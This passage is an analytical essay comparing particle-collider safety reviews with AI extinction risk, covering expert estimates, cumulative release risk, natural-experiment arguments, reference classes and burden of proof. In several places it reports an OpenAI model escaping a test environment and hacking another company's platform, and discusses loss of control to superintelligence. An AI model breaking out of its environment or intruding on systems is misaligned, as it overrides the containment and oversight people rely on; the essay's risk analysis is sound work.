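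Colliders seem to have played little part in the dispute that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. Axios compared the 10% estimates with the risks people would tolerate from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Mueller's *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) relies on a century of failed prophecies about war and does not mention colliders. The science writer Philip Ball also attacked the estimates without relying on the collider scare, writing in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10% seemed "plucked out of thin air".

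### How the cases differ

Some differences between colliders and AI affect how much risk people should accept. Others affect how large the risk is, or how confident anyone can be about its size.

| Feature | Colliders | AI | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested theory of the hazard | well-tested physics, with gaps | no agreed way to calculate the risk | less confidence in any estimate |
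| Natural experiment | cosmic rays | nothing comparable | less confidence in low estimates |
| Specified mechanism | three, each with several steps | many, mostly less precise | less confidence in high and low estimates |
| Experts who believe in the danger | very few | many, though others disagree | a higher estimate, but the same limit |
| Number of trials | a few machines over decades | frequent releases by rival developers | a stricter limit for each release |
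| One party abstains | its machine poses no risk | rivals may continue | perhaps a looser limit for one developer, but not for governments |

The physicists had a theory that made precise predictions, and experiments had tested it for decades. AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the probability of extinction, as AI Impacts points out in *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*. The lack of a method weakens both claims of one in a billion and claims of 99%. It also makes it harder to show that AI meets any given limit on extinction risk, but it doesn't change what the limit should be.

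Critics often complain that fears about AI lack a precise mechanism. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and objects that "AI" is too vague to be the hazard. Ball complains that Coxon, when asked by CNN how AI could kill everyone, cited a recent case in which an OpenAI model got out of a test environment and hacked into another company's platform. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* argues that killing everyone would also be difficult. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 830,000 alive.

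There are more detailed accounts of how AI might kill everyone. A paper by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, discussed in Gowers (2026), *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, sorts the ways this might happen into classes and gives a scenario for each. Gowers, a mathematician who has not made up his mind about the risk, warns that the objections that first occur to people have well-known replies.

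A vague mechanism can make the danger look larger or smaller than it is. The strangelet disaster required five conditions to all hold, so physicists could rule it out by refuting any one of them. AI might cause a catastrophe by several routes. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each would give a total risk of almost 10%, and refuting one would lower that by only about one percentage point. A system more capable than people might also find a route that nobody has thought of. But a critic can fairly reply that a long list of vague routes is easy to write, and that each 1% estimate needs its own justification.

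The clearest difference between colliders and AI is what experts believe about the risk. Kent observed that collider disasters generally depend on hypothetical phenomena for which there is no evidence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that John Ellis, who co-wrote CERN's 2008 review, later said there had been no scientific reason for the safety reviews and called them a "foregone conclusion". By contrast, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment methods.

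In a second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball disputes that people who build AI are the right experts. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate and benefits from the idea that it alone understands its dangerous creations. He also cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who attributes the OpenAI hacking incident to poor security. Ball is right that training language models does not make someone an authority on extinction. But poor security at a leading company is hardly reassuring, and his objection does not make the collider comparison any more so. The collider scare shows that outsiders can be wrong when nearly all the specialists disagree with them, which is not the situation with AI.

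*Challenger* is a closer match on this point. NASA's managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while engineers surveyed by Richard Feynman put it at about one in 100. Price concedes that those engineers knew their system far better than AI researchers can know one that does not yet exist. The engineers' warning would therefore deserve more weight than a warning about superintelligence. In both cases, however, expert concern raises the estimated risk without changing how much risk is acceptable.

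### Repeated releases and rival developers

CERN could decide once whether to start the LHC, but AI developers release new models every few months, and the risks accumulate. Häggström uses Scott Aaronson's limit of 2% as an example. If each release had a 2% chance of killing everyone, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases. Any limit on the total risk from AI therefore has to be divided among many models, so the limit for each must be stricter.

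*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends this argument to technology in general. It claims that people who accepted the first particle accelerator and the first atomic bomb will keep finding reasons to accept another small risk until one of them kills everybody. The conclusion holds only if the risks stay about the same size. If they were 1%, then 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on, the total would never exceed 2%. A commenter adds that AI might end this series of risks, because a successful project could make the world permanently safer. Nielsen doubts that any such success would be permanent. He thinks civilization has to solve the alignment problem "over and over again" as new technologies bring new dangers.

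Repeating an experiment is also different from releasing a new model. If the laws of nature do not allow dangerous strangelets, RHIC's last collision was as safe as its first. A new AI model may have abilities that no earlier one had, so the safety of its predecessors does not carry over in the same way. One advantage of gradual development is that smaller failures may reveal a problem in time. Plaga wanted to raise the LHC's energy in steps for much the same reason. Gradual development of AI helps in this way only if the dangerous behaviour appears first in a weaker model and somebody notices it.

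Cancelling RHIC would have removed whatever risk the collider posed, and no rival laboratory was racing to build a more dangerous one. If one AI developer stops, others can continue, so the relevant risk for its decision is how much continuing would add to the total. If the chance of extinction were 10% with the company continuing and 9.5% with it stopping, continuing would add half a percentage point, or about 42 million expected deaths. That is still far above every limit proposed for colliders.

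A company might argue that its presence reduces the risk because it is more careful than its rivals. If this is true, continuing could be right even when the overall risk is appalling. But each company has a reason to believe this about itself, and they can't all be more careful than average. Governments that could act together to stop every developer can't use this argument either. For them, the choice is between AI development and a general pause, so rivalry between companies is no reason to accept a looser limit.

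### Looking for an AI counterpart to cosmic rays

As Tegmark and Bostrom state, cosmic rays offer reassurance only if events equivalent to the experiment happen more often in nature. A similar argument for AI would need many earlier cases of comparable machines, and some way to tell whether they had killed their makers.

The safe record of existing AI is the most obvious candidate. Suppose developers have released 1,000 models and none has caused a catastrophe. If all the models were equally dangerous, this would exclude a risk above about 0.3% per model with 95% confidence. That limit is weak even before allowing for an observation selection effect, and the assumption of equal danger is false, because the danger people fear comes from abilities that earlier models lacked. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that year's International AI Safety Report, which concluded that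 current systems could not cause a loss of control. If so, we would expect them to have a good record whether or not later systems will be safe.

The safe record of older, weaker accelerators was better evidence about RHIC than the record of older AI systems is about newer ones. The Brookhaven panel expected strangelets to be more likely at lower energies, whereas older AI systems are less dangerous than newer ones. RHIC's search for harmless strangelets also found none, but searches for small failures in AI have found misbehaviour, including break-ins to real computer systems.

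Another candidate is the absence of visible alien machines. If other civilizations had often built AI that destroyed them and then spread through space in search of resources, astronomers might see its effects. They have seen none, which could suggest that such AI is rare. But nobody knows how many civilizations have been able to build it. In the cosmic-ray argument, physicists could estimate N, the number of natural collisions, from measurements. Here N would be the number of those civilizations, and it might be zero. An AI could also kill its makers and stay on its own planet, where no astronomer could detect it. Any place that expanding machines had already overrun would have no observers left to report them. The absence of visible machines is also equally compatible with the idea that civilizations usually destroy themselves before they spread.

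The rise of humans is a natural experiment, and its results aren't reassuring for the less intelligent party. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected estimates of the share of species that die out when a much more capable species or genus arises. They range from zero to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.7%. Using a geometric mean, which gives less weight to the largest values, lowers the average to 0.5%. The high figures come from large animals that disappeared soon after people arrived.

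These figures are poor evidence about AI too. They measure the share of species that disappeared, not the chance that our own will. Human intelligence also evolved together with a drive to compete. Pinker argues that a designed intelligence need not want to dominate anyone, though people also destroyed many species without wanting to dominate them, by taking their land. People are also designing AI, whereas mammoths had no part in designing humans. The comparison gives a reason to take the danger seriously, but it can't set a bound on the risk as cosmic rays did for colliders.

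Freitas-Groff also considers governments and corporations, which are in some sense more intelligent than any single person. They control a large share of the world's resources and have not caused human extinction. But they are made up of people, who would die in the same catastrophe, and they need those people's cooperation. An AI that could replace its human workers would not depend on people in this way.

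### Which cases belong in the class

The reference class is very small. In late 2023, AI Impacts looked for cases where scientists had asked whether their research might end the world, and found five: the atomic bomb, recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms), RHIC, sending messages to possible aliens, and AI.

The lesson depends on which cases are included. The bomb and RHIC alone suggest that scientists should do the calculation and then proceed, but the history of recombinant DNA suggests that they should stop first. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments because nobody could calculate the danger, and they complied. After a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, most of the research resumed under strict rules, which the National Institutes of Health made a condition of funding.

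Messages to aliens are a less encouraging case. Some astronomers feared that they might attract a hostile civilization. In 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a principle that a representative international body should decide whether to send them, but the academy never adopted it. In 2015, 28 scientists and business leaders called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more, but AI Impacts found a transmission as recent as 2017. A small group could therefore continue without settling the question or getting anyone's consent. That situation resembles AI development more closely than the collider reviews do.

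AI Impacts concluded that scientists usually agree the acceptable risk of extinction should be extremely small, but its three cases give this limited support. The proposed limits range from Aaronson's 2% for AI to Kent's 10⁻²² a year for colliders, a difference of about 20 orders of magnitude. The cases firmly support only the weaker claim that every proposed limit is below the 5–10% risk that the median AI researcher estimated in the survey AI Impacts used.

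The list also omits dangers that nobody foresaw, because a case entered it only if scientists thought of the danger, discussed it and left a record. Nielsen's examples of unforeseen dangers include leaded petrol and CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Neither threatened extinction, but both show that an absence of early warnings is not evidence of safety. Castle Bravo, the bomb test that far exceeded its predicted yield, would be another example.

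Readers of the survey suggested adding nuclear arsenals, the quarantine of astronauts returning from the Moon, and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The Moon quarantine would be another precaution against a danger that never appeared. The danger from nuclear arsenals was plainly real, and Nielsen credits Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov with each preventing a full-scale nuclear exchange.

Adding an earlier nuclear warning to the reference class would change the lesson further. UnHerd recounts that the chemist Frederick Soddy argued as early as 1909 that splitting atoms might release enough energy for terrible weapons. Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the nucleus, was among the physicists who doubted this, but Soddy was right. The class would then include a case in which eminent experts dismissed a correct warning about a new technology.

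Estimates depend so much on the choice of cases that people can argue indefinitely by exchanging reference classes, a habit Freitas-Groff calls "reference-class tennis". The exchange can still be informative, because it shows which comparison someone needs to reach a high or low estimate. Freitas-Groff's own classes give probabilities of extinction from AI by 2070 between one in 10,000 and one in six.

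### False alarms and standards of proof

Some people cite the colliders as reassurance, using how often past alarms proved true as a base rate for estimating the risk from AI. Others cite them to argue for a strict standard of proof that AI developers should have to meet before they proceed.

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, makes the base-rate argument by citing the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". But that rate would be zero in any world where people were alive to calculate it. Freitas-Groff shows that it is also weak evidence when there are few cases. On one standard starting assumption, if *n* threatening inventions have caused no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next one will is 0.5/(*n* + 1). This gives 0.6% with 81 inventions, but 12.5% with only the three settled cases in the AI Impacts survey (the bomb, recombinant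 DNA and RHIC). The higher figure is close to the estimates that the base rate is supposed to discredit, although it comes almost entirely from the starting assumption.

Longer lists also have problems. In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, Miron concludes from past errors that people overestimate the harm new technologies will do. But four of his six examples are predictions that personal computers, the internet or the iPhone would matter little. The people who made them underestimated a technology, so their mistakes are not evidence against a warning that AI will be powerful.

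Mueller's examples are more relevant, since they include a 1979 prediction by the political scientist Hans Morgenthau that nuclear war was unavoidable. No such war has happened, which discredits his certainty, but a world with a 30% chance of nuclear war would usually have avoided one too. Mueller complains that if people are still here in ten years, those who gave AI a 10% chance of killing everyone will say they were 90% right. The complaint is fair, but sceptics couldn't draw much support from survival either, because it is weak evidence against any moderate risk. Some past dangers also receded because people acted on the warnings. Y2K is a better example for sceptics, since Pinker reports that many countries and small businesses did nothing to prepare and had no trouble.

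Whether a standard of proof is reasonable does not depend on whether the alarm turned out to be false. Physicists were right to look for gaps in the collider safety arguments even though the colliders were harmless, because they could not have known this without looking. Howard accepts this, since he approves of the extra calculations at CERN. He objects to stopping a project whenever the probability of disaster remains above zero, but few people who want strict rules for AI demand a probability of zero. Price adds that worries about tiny probabilities are irrelevant when the claimed probability of disaster is "very far from tiny".

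The harder disagreement is over who should bear the burden of proof. Price and Häggström put it on those who say that AI is safe, because dismissing a real danger would do far more harm than heeding a false one. Pinker would reply that false alarms can be catastrophic too. Howard doubts that anyone can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event. If he is right, AI developers can't meet a numerical standard, but critics can't refute their safety claims with numbers either. The German ruling on the LHC offers a way to divide the burden, since it required critics to explain the danger coherently first. AI critics can more plausibly claim to have done this than the collider plaintiffs could, because the systems they fear are extensions of existing ones that have already misbehaved.

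The early caution about recombinant DNA shows why a strict standard can be reasonable even if the alarm proves false. Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but that with no data to guide them "it was sensible to choose the prudent approach". They gradually relaxed the rules as safe experiments accumulated. The pause delayed some research, but biologists could still correct their mistake.
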